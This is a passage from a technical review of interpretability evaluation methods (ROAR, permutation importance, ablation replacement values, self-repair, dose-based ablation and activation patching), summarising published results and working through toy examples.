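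The pattern of deletions can also leak the label. If researchers mask "bad" in negative reviews, where it supports the label, and leave it in positive ones, a model trained on the masked reviews can learn that "bad" means a positive review. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced ROAR's worse-than-random results on three small image collections and traced them largely to a leak of this kind. ROAR deletes the highest-ranked pixels first, so it leaves in place the pixels with negative scores, which count against the correct label.

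Suppose that whiskers appear in photographs of cats and, less often, of otters. In cat photographs they support the label, so ROAR deletes them. In otter photographs they count against "otter", so they stay. If a fifth of the photographs with whiskers show otters before the deletions, all of them do afterwards. A new classifier trained on the altered photographs therefore does well, and the importance method is rated poorly even though its ranking was correct. When Cai and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, retrained accuracy in one example was 6 per cent lower than with random deletion. Hooker and colleagues found a similar effect. Squaring the scores, which also removes the sign, made the three weak methods slightly better than random.

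Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and fine-tuning only the classifier's last layer. This is about 100 times faster than retraining, and freezing the other layers gives the classifier less opportunity to pick up information that it used to ignore. It seems a sensible compromise between deletion and retraining, although part of the evidence for it is weak. Integrated gradients ranks best on the small datasets, and they cite this as support for the test because theory led them to expect it, but a benchmark is supposed to check such expectations. On one larger transformer, integrated gradients was again hardly better than random.

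Song, Cha and Seo (2026) raise a more basic objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. By the data processing inequality from information theory, processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so blurring a map of pixel scores without consulting the classifier can't make the map more informative about the classifier. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter improved it in 74.

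The likely reason is that deleting pixels according to a blurry map removes connected patches. Using photographs of birds, Song and colleagues compared two kinds of deletion that don't depend on any classifier. They deleted either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same area. With 90 per cent of the image gone, retrained classifiers reached 61.95 per cent accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered and 5.33 per cent when they formed a rectangle. Scattered deletion leaves a coarse picture of the whole bird, but a large rectangle often removes it.

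Song and colleagues also prove the point with an example that amounts to two coin tosses, where the label is the result of the first. A poor model relies on the second coin, so an accurate importance map marks that coin. ROAR deletes it, and a new model uses the first coin and scores 100 per cent, which counts as a failure for the map. Another map marks the first coin for every model, so it contains no information about any of them. Deleting that coin cuts retrained accuracy to 50 per cent, the best possible ROAR result. This map does better than the accurate one because it marks the coin the task needs, which is not the coin the poor model uses.

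Song and colleagues want researchers to keep using ROAR but to report how blurry their maps are alongside it. The test is still in use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as one of the more defensible criteria, though computationally demanding. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a new importance method and takes the method's steep ROAR curve as proof that it best identifies the features essential to the model's decisions. The curve alone doesn't establish that, since a smoother map can also make the curve steeper.

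### Shuffling a column

For tabular data there is a cheaper test, permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. The researcher shuffles one column across the rows, leaves the model and the other columns alone, and computes

importance of feature j = error with column j shuffled − error on the original table.

Every shuffled value is a real one from another row, so no single entry looks strange. The combinations can be. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, give the example of a table that records sex and pregnancy, where shuffling makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. (This is the statistician Giles Hooker; Sara Hooker led the work on ROAR.)

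Hooker and Mentch's main evidence is a simulation in which the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features have a weight of 1, and two of those five have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Shuffling gave the right order of importance for linear regression. For neural networks and random forests, which average many decision trees, it ranked the correlated pair above the other three features of equal weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Hooker and Mentch attribute this to extrapolation, because shuffling produces many rows where one of the correlated features is high and the other is low. A linear model applies the same weights everywhere, but a flexible model has little or no data to constrain its predictions for such rows.

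They recommend three alternatives: drawing new values that fit the rest of the row, dropping the column and retraining, or shuffling it and retraining. For a linear model all of these give an importance roughly proportional to

βⱼ² Σᵢ δᵢⱼ²,

where βⱼ is the weight of feature j, and δᵢⱼ is the part of its value in row i that the other features cannot predict. If two inputs are identical, δ is zero in every row and both get an importance of zero, whatever the model does with them. Hooker and Mentch recognise that their alternatives mark down correlated features, and suggest removing pairs of features together and retraining.

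In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important when they shuffled it and quite unimportant when they also retrained the forest. They treat the first result as misleading. Both results could be right, though, if the forest used temperature but the task didn't need it because other columns could have taken its place.

Researchers can avoid strange rows without retraining by changing how they shuffle. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) convert each feature to a bell-curve scale, predict it from the other features, and shuffle only the prediction errors. They add the shuffled errors back to the predictions and return to the original scale. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between the features is a Gaussian copula.

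Restricted shuffling can give a feature a much lower importance than ordinary shuffling does. In a regression on Boston house prices, ordinary shuffling gave ZN, a land-zoning feature, an importance of about 220. The variance of the prices was only about 84, so with ZN shuffled the model did much worse than guessing the average price for every house. Restricted shuffling reduced the importance to 0.72, but a second restricted method gave 54, so the result still depends heavily on how researchers generate the new values. The restrictions made much less difference for a random forest on the same data.

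Restricted shuffling also changes what "importance" means. When Borgonovo and colleagues returned to Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the true importance of each correlated feature fell from 0.1667 to 0.0332 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, although its weight in the formula stayed at 1. Borgonovo and colleagues say that their measure captures only what a feature contributes beyond all the others. For the model that uses only x₁, that contribution is zero, because x₂ determines x₁ and leaves nothing to shuffle. Restricted shuffling would therefore miss the only input the model uses, even though it tests the original model on natural inputs.

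This gives some support to the older practice of breaking the link between features. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends that practice on causal grounds. It argues that to learn what happens when someone sets one input, researchers should let the other inputs vary as they normally do, without adjusting them to match. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the question. It compares the two approaches using Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. For the model that uses only x₁, breaking the link gives x₁ all the credit. Preserving the link gives each input half the credit, because the output can be predicted from either one.

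Chen and colleagues show the same effect in health data. They trained a model to predict death within five years without giving it body mass index. Scores that break the links between features gave the index no credit, while scores that preserve those links gave it some, because it correlates with features that the model does receive. Breaking the links suits someone who has been refused a loan and wants to know what the bank's model responds to. In a test on loan data, changes chosen this way lowered the predicted risk of default much further than changes chosen by preserving the links. Preserving the links suits a biologist who is looking for the genes behind a drug response and cares little about any one model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, this approach found more of the 40 than breaking the links did.

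The loan applicant is asking what the model uses. The biologist is asking about the data, which is closer to asking what the task needs but not the same, since a gene can be credited even when another gene would do just as well. More recent work seems to accept that there is a trade-off. *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, a 2026 paper, breaks the links between features by default and separately reports the effect of preserving them.

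### Training a model to cope with missing inputs

Another solution is to make missing inputs a normal part of training, so that researchers can run deletion tests on the deployed model itself. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue for this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, though they reject the usual objection that deletion leaves it unclear why the output changed. They argue that, for a single trained model, the output clearly changed because the researcher replaced some words. Asking what would have happened if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model.

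One objection to explaining a model by removing inputs is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the results may not. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to label single words as positive or negative, then tests it by replacing the word with a blank. The classifier never saw a blank in training, so its answer depends largely on its random starting weights and the training settings. Every importance score compares the classifier's answer for the original word with that arbitrary answer.

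Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training, which pairs each training text with a copy that has the same label but 50 to 95 per cent of its words blanked out at random. The method lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six data sets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend the idea by leaving half of each training batch intact and blanking out anywhere from none to all of the words in the other half. On average across 16 data sets, RoBERTa models trained this way lost no accuracy on intact text. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger model sometimes failed to converge on two artificial tasks, at worst in three of five runs.

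They also checked whether the blanks had become familiar by comparing the model's internal states on the test texts with those on other texts that had random blanks. The models trained with blanks passed this check far more consistently than ordinary ones. Passing can't prove that an input is in-distribution, but a second result supports that conclusion. When every word was blanked out, the models trained with blanks did about as well as always choosing the most common label, while ordinary models did worse.

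Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's method is meant to make the measured model and the deployed model the same, so the developer has to include the blanks in training before deployment. If a developer trains a copy with blanks to study an assistant already in use, the results are again about a different model. The evidence for the method is also fairly narrow. RoBERTa was originally trained to fill in gaps in text, and the team leaves models that predict the next token, as chat assistants do, to future work.

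Training with blanks may also change which words a model uses. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Hase and colleagues searched at random for the words whose removal would most reduce the model's confidence. Removing them lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 55.78 points and that of a model trained with blanks by 31.62. Hase and colleagues attribute the gap to the ordinary model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. But the model trained with blanks may also have learned to spread its reliance over more words, and these figures don't show which explanation is right.

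When a model trained with blanks gets worse without a word, researchers can largely rule out unfamiliarity as the cause, so the drop is better evidence of use than it would be for an ordinary model. An absence of any drop is harder to interpret. Training with blanks on the two identical inputs could produce a model that computes

f = x₁ + x₂(1 − x₁²).

When x₁ is present, the second term is zero and the answer depends on x₁ alone. When x₁ is blank (zero), the answer depends on x₂. Blanking out x₁ therefore does not reduce accuracy, even though it is the only input the model uses on intact data. A researcher could expose that reliance by reversing x₁ and leaving x₂ unchanged, which would make every answer wrong, but that combination never appeared in training.

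## Deleting a component: replacement values and compensation

To delete a component from a network, researchers have to choose a value to replace its output. A developer can train a model to treat a blank as a missing word, but the components inside a network usually have no equivalent of that blank. Suppose researchers want to know whether the chemistry assistant relies on a certain attention head when it predicts boiling points. Cutting the head out of the program has the same effect as making it add zeros to the residual stream, and the head may never output zeros on a real question.

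Replacing a component's output with a badly chosen value can give the rest of the network misleading input and make the component look more important than it is. Later components may also compensate for part of the deletion, which makes the deleted component look less important than it is. A single ablation result can contain both errors, in unknown proportions.

### Four replacement values

Researchers mostly use four replacements for a component's activation on an input x:

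- Zero ablation puts in zero.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average activation over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in its activation on another input, drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation puts in whichever constant keeps the ablated model's outputs closest, on average, to the original's.

Li and Janson (2024) introduced the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They search for the constant with the kind of algorithm used to train a network, but keep all the weights fixed. None of the four replacements depends on x, so each removes everything the activation conveyed about x. Adding random noise to the activation, or taking its value from a closely matched prompt, may leave some of that information.

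Suppose a component's activation is 9 for half of all inputs and 11 for the other half. Later layers subtract 10, so the model outputs −1 or +1.

| Method | Value put in | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 101 |
| Mean | 10 | 1 |
| Resample | 9 or 11 at random | 2 |
| Optimal | 10 | 1 |

No constant can bring the error below 1, so that much of the error comes from losing the information. The other 100 points under zero ablation come from giving the later layers a value far outside their usual range. Resampling uses only values the component normally produces, but half of the time it picks the wrong one, which results in a larger average error than using the mean. The mean is the best constant here because the later layers only subtract, but it may not be in a real network.

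### Causal scrubbing and the case for resampling

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, prefers resampling and built a method around it in 2022. *Causal scrubbing* tests a hypothesis about what each part of a model computes. Suppose the hypothesis is that one component of the chemistry assistant records only whether a compound is an alcohol. The researchers replace the component's activation for ethanol with its activation for some other alcohol, and if the hypothesis is right, the assistant should predict about as well as before. For components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, they take the activation from any input at all. The score is

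% loss recovered = 100 × (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss),

where loss measures prediction error, and the random loss comes from shuffling the model's outputs among the questions. If the original loss is 2, the random loss 5 and the scrubbed loss 2.6, the hypothesis recovers 80 per cent.

One of the Redwood team's three objections to zero and mean ablation is that both can produce activations unlike any natural ones. If a component's natural activations form a ring, for instance, their mean lies in the empty middle.

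Mean ablation can also have an arbitrary effect on performance. Suppose a component is irrelevant to the boiling points of salts, but setting it to its mean makes the assistant predict higher boiling points. The component will look useful if the assistant already guesses too high for salts, and harmful if it guesses too low.

The last objection to replacing a component's output with a constant is that the model may depend on how that output varies. Developers sometimes train networks with dropout, which switches off random components so that the network learns to work without them. Redwood imagines a model that normally uses components M1 and M2, but has learned through dropout to use M3 when M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero activates M3, so performance barely changes and M2 seems irrelevant. Resampling M2 gives the later layers a plausible but wrong value, so M3 stays unused and performance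 falls. Redwood calls this example somewhat unrealistic, but it has the same structure as a model that uses its second input only when the first is blank.

Recent papers still use mean and zero ablation despite these objections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats all three but still uses mean ablation to check its findings, arguing that the loss of rigour is tolerable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value but uses it for the main experiments, then reruns them with mean ablation.

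### Lost information and misleading values

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance: deletion, which removes what the activation conveyed about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information. A new value might make the assistant process ethanol as if it were benzene, or it might contradict what other components passed on, so that later activations become incoherent. Only the damage from deletion reflects the component's importance. Resampling can cause both kinds of spoofing, even though every value it inserts is a real one.

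Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by replacing a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. If a replacement is random and independent of the input, its average loss is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. All of these replacements remove the same information, so any loss above that of the best constant must come from spoofing.

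Li and Janson measured the extra loss in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, on a name-completion task that Wang and colleagues had made a standard test case in 2022. In a typical prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the right continuation is "Mary". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that under resampling and 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation. So for a typical component, about nine-tenths of the loss under zero ablation came from the inserted zeros rather than the missing information.

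Optimal ablation also has weaknesses. A component may have no neutral value, in which case even the best constant distorts the network's computation somewhat. The method also measures how well the network could do without the component if every weight stayed fixed, which is not quite the same as how much the model relies on it. A well-chosen constant might make the component look dispensable by activating a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

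They also consider training with dropout, which would make a zero output mean only that the component is missing. But dropout would change the model under study and tend to spread each computation over many components.

### One circuit, many scores

The choice of replacement also affects claims about groups of components. A circuit is a set of components, often with particular connections between them, that researchers believe carries out a task. To test it, they usually ablate everything else and measure how much of the behaviour survives. This is the circuit's faithfulness. For name completion, a common score is

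faithfulness = 100 × (logit of "Mary" − logit of "John", circuit alone) / (the same difference, full model),

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before it converts the scores into probabilities.

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87 per cent for their circuit in GPT-2 small. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit while varying details that seem minor. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of connections but ablated whole heads. Ablating connections, which is closer to their description, raised the median score well above 100 per cent. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit leaves out. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit alone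 gave the wrong name the higher logit.

The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 500 per cent, which average 288. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the scores were substantially higher, and on a few prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score but match the model poorly on many individual prompts.

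Some of this variation is legitimate, because different ablations remove different information. Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose weights come from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, and the model fails. An earlier benchmark had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct, and three automatic search methods seemed to fall short of it, although they used resampling or something close to it. When Miller and colleagues had the methods ablate connections and compared the results with the resampling circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

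A claim that a model uses a component should therefore say what the component's output was replaced with. If researchers replace a head's output in the chemistry assistant with its output on other boiling-point questions, they keep whatever those questions have in common, such as the information that the answer should be a temperature. Zero ablation removes that information too. If the assistant relies on the head for that information but not for the specific temperature, zero ablation would damage its answer and resampling would not, and both results would be right.

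The choice of replacement value doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that a model uses for off-by-one addition, in which every sum comes out one too high. Ablating them returned the model to ordinary addition on every test question, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value tailored to each question. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that a result can be statistically significant under one kind of ablation and not under another without the two disagreeing. A direct comparison of ablation types in its own data found no difference that survived correction for multiple tests. A sensible approach is to measure how much the choice matters by applying several replacements to the same set of heads, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does.

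### The Hydra effect

A faithfulness test keeps the circuit and ablates the rest of the model. Researchers can also ablate the circuit and keep the rest, which should make the behaviour disappear if the circuit is complete. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores both tests on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is performance with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 when kept and 0 when ablated. The second score may stay above 0 if other components compensate. Wang and colleagues had already found that when they ablated the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads began to copy it.

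McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a famous player played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, excluding its influence on other layers. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it would be expected to be at least as large because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information they need.

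To find out why, McGrath and colleagues resampled one layer at a time and compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer add more to the answer. In the intact model, many late MLPs lower the top answer's logit; after the ablation, they lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the cause, but DeepMind trained this model without it.

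McGrath and colleagues describe the two responses with a simple model. An input u sets a component to x = u, and the output is y = x + f(x, u). In the first version, f = −x, so a later part erases whatever x contributes and y is always 0. In the second, f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise, so a backup supplies the answer when x is missing and y is u either way. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both versions, so an ablation that causes no drop doesn't show which one applies. The use claim is false in the first version, where x makes no net difference to the intact model's output, and true in the second, where x provides all of it.

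### Self-repair in single heads

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models, on general text like that used in training. For the Pythia-1B model they used a million tokens. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

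If a head adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The study focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and found self-repair in many later-layer heads in every model family tested. The self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later parts of the model overcorrected, so the ablation raised the correct answer's logit.

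Part of the repair needs no backup at all. Before computing the logits, these models divide the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, a step called layer normalisation. A head that contributes to the right answer usually points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, so ablating it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it,

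change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, deleting the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. The replacement value also affects S/S′. For one head in a smaller Pythia model, the ratio was above 1 on 91 per cent of the selected tokens under resampling and on all of them under zero ablation.

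Another part of the repair comes from neurons that partly cancel earlier components. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but different neurons did this on different prompts. In one model's last layer, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens studied.

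A small drop after a component is deleted is weak evidence that the component is unimportant, because other parts may have made up for its loss. Rushing and Nanda think this does limited damage to circuit research, since researchers mainly need to tell important components from unimportant ones, and a few components matter far more than the rest. If other parts repair 70 per cent of the loss, deleting a head with a direct effect of 2 still causes a drop of 0.6, which stands out among heads that contribute 0.05. Researchers are more likely to rank components wrongly when their effects are closer in size. With 90 per cent repair, deleting a head that contributes 0.5 causes a drop of only 0.05, so the head looks less important than one that contributes 0.1 and whose loss isn't repaired.

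### Ablations as doses

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the opposition behind compensation already exists in the intact model and that an ablation only releases it. Researchers usually describe compensation instead as the network's response to damage. The paper places every replacement value on a single scale.

They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. In each model, one or two neurons, the "core", carry slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. Then

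m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2, Δ = a(x′) − a(x), λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where v is the replacement value and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 it sits halfway between the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. At λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite verdict.

Suppose a(x) = 4 and a(x′) = 0, so m = 2 and Δ = −4. "Deleting" the neuron by setting it to zero gives λ = 2(2 − 0)/(−4) = −1, which inserts the opposite signal. The same ablation changes nothing on the partner statement x′, because the neuron is already at zero there. If we add a second pair with activations of 5 and 3, the mean over all four statements is 3.

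| Neuron's own value | Partner's value | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 4 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

Zero ablation gives the last statement a dose of +4, four times its normal signal. Mean ablation gives doses that average zero over the four statements, but none of the four doses is itself zero. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation gave doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude, because the formula divides by Δ, which is very small for some pairs. Resampling from a balanced set gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the borrowed activation comes from a statement of the same kind.

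Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later parts of the network respond to the dose. They looked at 81 directions, which are mostly single neurons, downstream of the core. For each one they replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, with the core there at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin for the correct verdict fell. This is the direction's contribution E. It is positive if the direction supports the verdict and negative if it opposes it. Their law is

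E(λ) = own + γλ,

where own is the contribution when the core is neutral and γ is a fixed slope. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay. For one Gemma neuron, the fitted values are own = −0.195 and γ = −0.653. Its contribution is −0.85 in the intact model, −0.20 when the core is neutral and +0.46 when the core is reversed. Someone who compared only the first and last figures might conclude that the neuron had switched sides to rescue the verdict, although the same straight line covers all three.

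The shape of the response matters because a backup that switches on after damage should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to measurements at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them on new measurements at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues count 68 of the 81 directions as following the law, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. To qualify, a direction needs a slope reliably different from zero, but not a close fit. For two of the 68, the line explains less than a tenth of the variation in the simplest version of the fit.

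Two further results suggest that the slopes are a property of the network rather than a product of the experiment. Their sizes correlate with how closely the core's output weights match each direction's input weights, which can be calculated without running the model. In the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and Wang and colleagues had labelled five of them as backups.

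If this account is right, researchers can again infer much about the original model from the ablated one, because the rest of the model still works as it did, with later components following the same rule before and after the ablation. The drop then measures the component's net effect. When a head adds x and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x, the head's net contribution in the original model is 0.3x, so a drop of 0.3x underestimates only its direct effect. Researchers still need to know the dose. Moving the core from 1 to −1 changes a counterweight's contribution twice as much as moving it from 1 to 0, so studies that use different replacements can disagree about the size of the compensation even when the model behaves identically. Setting the neuron to m for each pair gives a dose of zero, but this requires a matched partner for every input, and many tasks have no obvious one.

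### Standing opposition and dormant backups

The evidence for the law comes from one true-or-false task with a one-word answer, and from the name-completion test. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their weights link them to words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie", so the proportion that follow the law may be quite different elsewhere in the network. They claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1, because the responses level off beyond that range, and ordinary ablations often fall outside it. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation fell outside the range for 40 per cent of prompt pairs at one of the two core heads. The measurements at ½ and −½ lie between the fitted points, so they show that the response is smooth but not that it is straight, and a slightly curved line predicted them better.

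A direction with a negative slope doesn't always oppose the verdict in the intact model. One Mistral direction has own = +0.302 and a slope of γ = −0.083, so it already supports the verdict in the intact model and supports it more as the core's signal weakens.

Dormant backups remain possible, and the test for a slope could miss one. Suppose a core a and a backup b combine as the two identical inputs did in the model trained with blanks, giving a + b(1 − a²). The backup's contribution is zero at both ends of the dose scale and peaks in the middle, so a straight line through the three fitted doses would be flat, and the direction would be among the 13 that did not qualify. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out components that activate only under ablation.

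*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows mathematically that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. It proposes ablating the main components first, then ranking the others by how much more damage ablating each one does than it did in the intact model. In the name-completion circuit, this method recovered the known backups. These backups also weaken Li and Janson's argument that spare mechanisms are unlikely, because a replacement constant chosen to optimise the rest of the network's performance could activate them.

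Both processes may occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Heads that had been suppressing the answer suppressed it less and less, as the dose account predicts, while backup heads contributed more. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so the signal that triggers this response must reach the backups at least partly by other routes. Ahmad and colleagues' comparison of weights covers only direct connections, so it would not detect those routes.

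## Internal states that the model never reaches by itself

A dormant backup can make a component look unimportant even when the model relies on it. Changing an internal state can lead to the opposite mistake. The change may open a hidden pathway, so that the output comes from a computation the original model never performs on natural inputs. If the output matches what researchers predicted, they may wrongly conclude that the model normally uses that state as they supposed. This mistake is harder to notice because the experiment seems to have succeeded.

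In such a case, no weight has changed and the effect on the output is real, but that effect is not evidence for a use claim. Badly chosen ablation values can cause the same problem, though it is most serious when researchers search for whichever change gives the output they want.

### Swapping part of a state

An interchange intervention is a form of activation patching that tests what a part of an internal state represents. It uses two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose researchers think a certain part of the chemistry assistant's state records whether a compound is an alcohol. The base question is about ethane and the source question is about ethanol. The researchers run the model on the ethane question but give that part the value it had for ethanol. If they are right, the assistant should predict a higher boiling point, as if ethane were an alcohol.

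The difficulty is knowing which part to swap, since networks often spread one variable over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns the part from data. In the simplest case the part is a single direction v of length 1, and the swap is

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v,

which changes how far the state extends along v and nothing else. A training algorithm adjusts v, with the model's weights frozen, until the swaps produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. Researchers then test v on new pairs of inputs. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

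The training rewards v only for the output. If two directions both lead to the predicted output, one through the model's usual computation and the other through a hidden pathway, the training does not favor the first.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues prove that swapping individual coordinates between natural states can almost always produce a state outside the natural set. The circle described earlier is a simple case, since combining the coordinates of two points in it can give a third point outside it. The general proof assumes that no swap ever leaves the set. We can then take any list of coordinate values that each occur in some natural state, start from a state with the right first value, swap in the second value from a state that has it, and continue through the list. Every step stays inside the set, so the set contains every such combination. A convex set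 with this property must be a box whose sides line up with the axes, so for any other convex shape, some swap produces an unnatural state.

This doesn't show that typical swaps are unnatural, so Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods on Llama models: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks states into features), and DAS. In each case, the altered states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. This held even for methods that change the output as intended with high accuracy.

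Divergence is harmless, in Grant and colleagues' terms, when the rest of the network ignores it. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v makes no difference to anything the layer passes on. Divergence can be pernicious when it opens a hidden pathway. In one of their examples, a layer has three units whose outputs add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. The natural states are these:

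| State | Class | Active unit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | A | First |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | A | Second |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | None |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | B | None |

The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to either B state gives a positive score, so the patch seems to work. For the second B state, the patch activates the first unit, as a natural A state can. For the first B state, it activates only the third unit, which adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive. That result is 0.5 on the patched state but never above 0 on a natural one, so the network does not use the third unit to recognise natural A states.

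A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the same patched state gives class A when a separate context value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above 0.75. Natural inputs give class C only when that value is at least 1. Researchers who tested only low context values would miss the patch's switch to class C, and they can't test every context.

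Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim. The claim that adding the difference can switch the network to class A is true for both B states, but the claim that the patch shows how the network normally recognises class A is false for the first. Even a change that the next layer ignores would matter for a claim about what each weight in that layer contributes.

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps altered states close to natural states with the same variable values. At low strengths, the penalty reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. In small artificial tasks, directions that produced less divergence during training also worked better on new classes. Keeping altered states close to natural ones makes them less likely to activate hidden pathways, but even a small departure may activate one.

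### The dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how a search like DAS can find a misleading direction. For a direction to change the output as predicted, the state's value along it must differ between the base and source inputs, and moving the state along it must affect the output. A direction the model really uses has both properties, but the search can also get both by combining two unrelated directions. One is a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the other is a dormant direction, which could affect the output but hardly varies on natural inputs.

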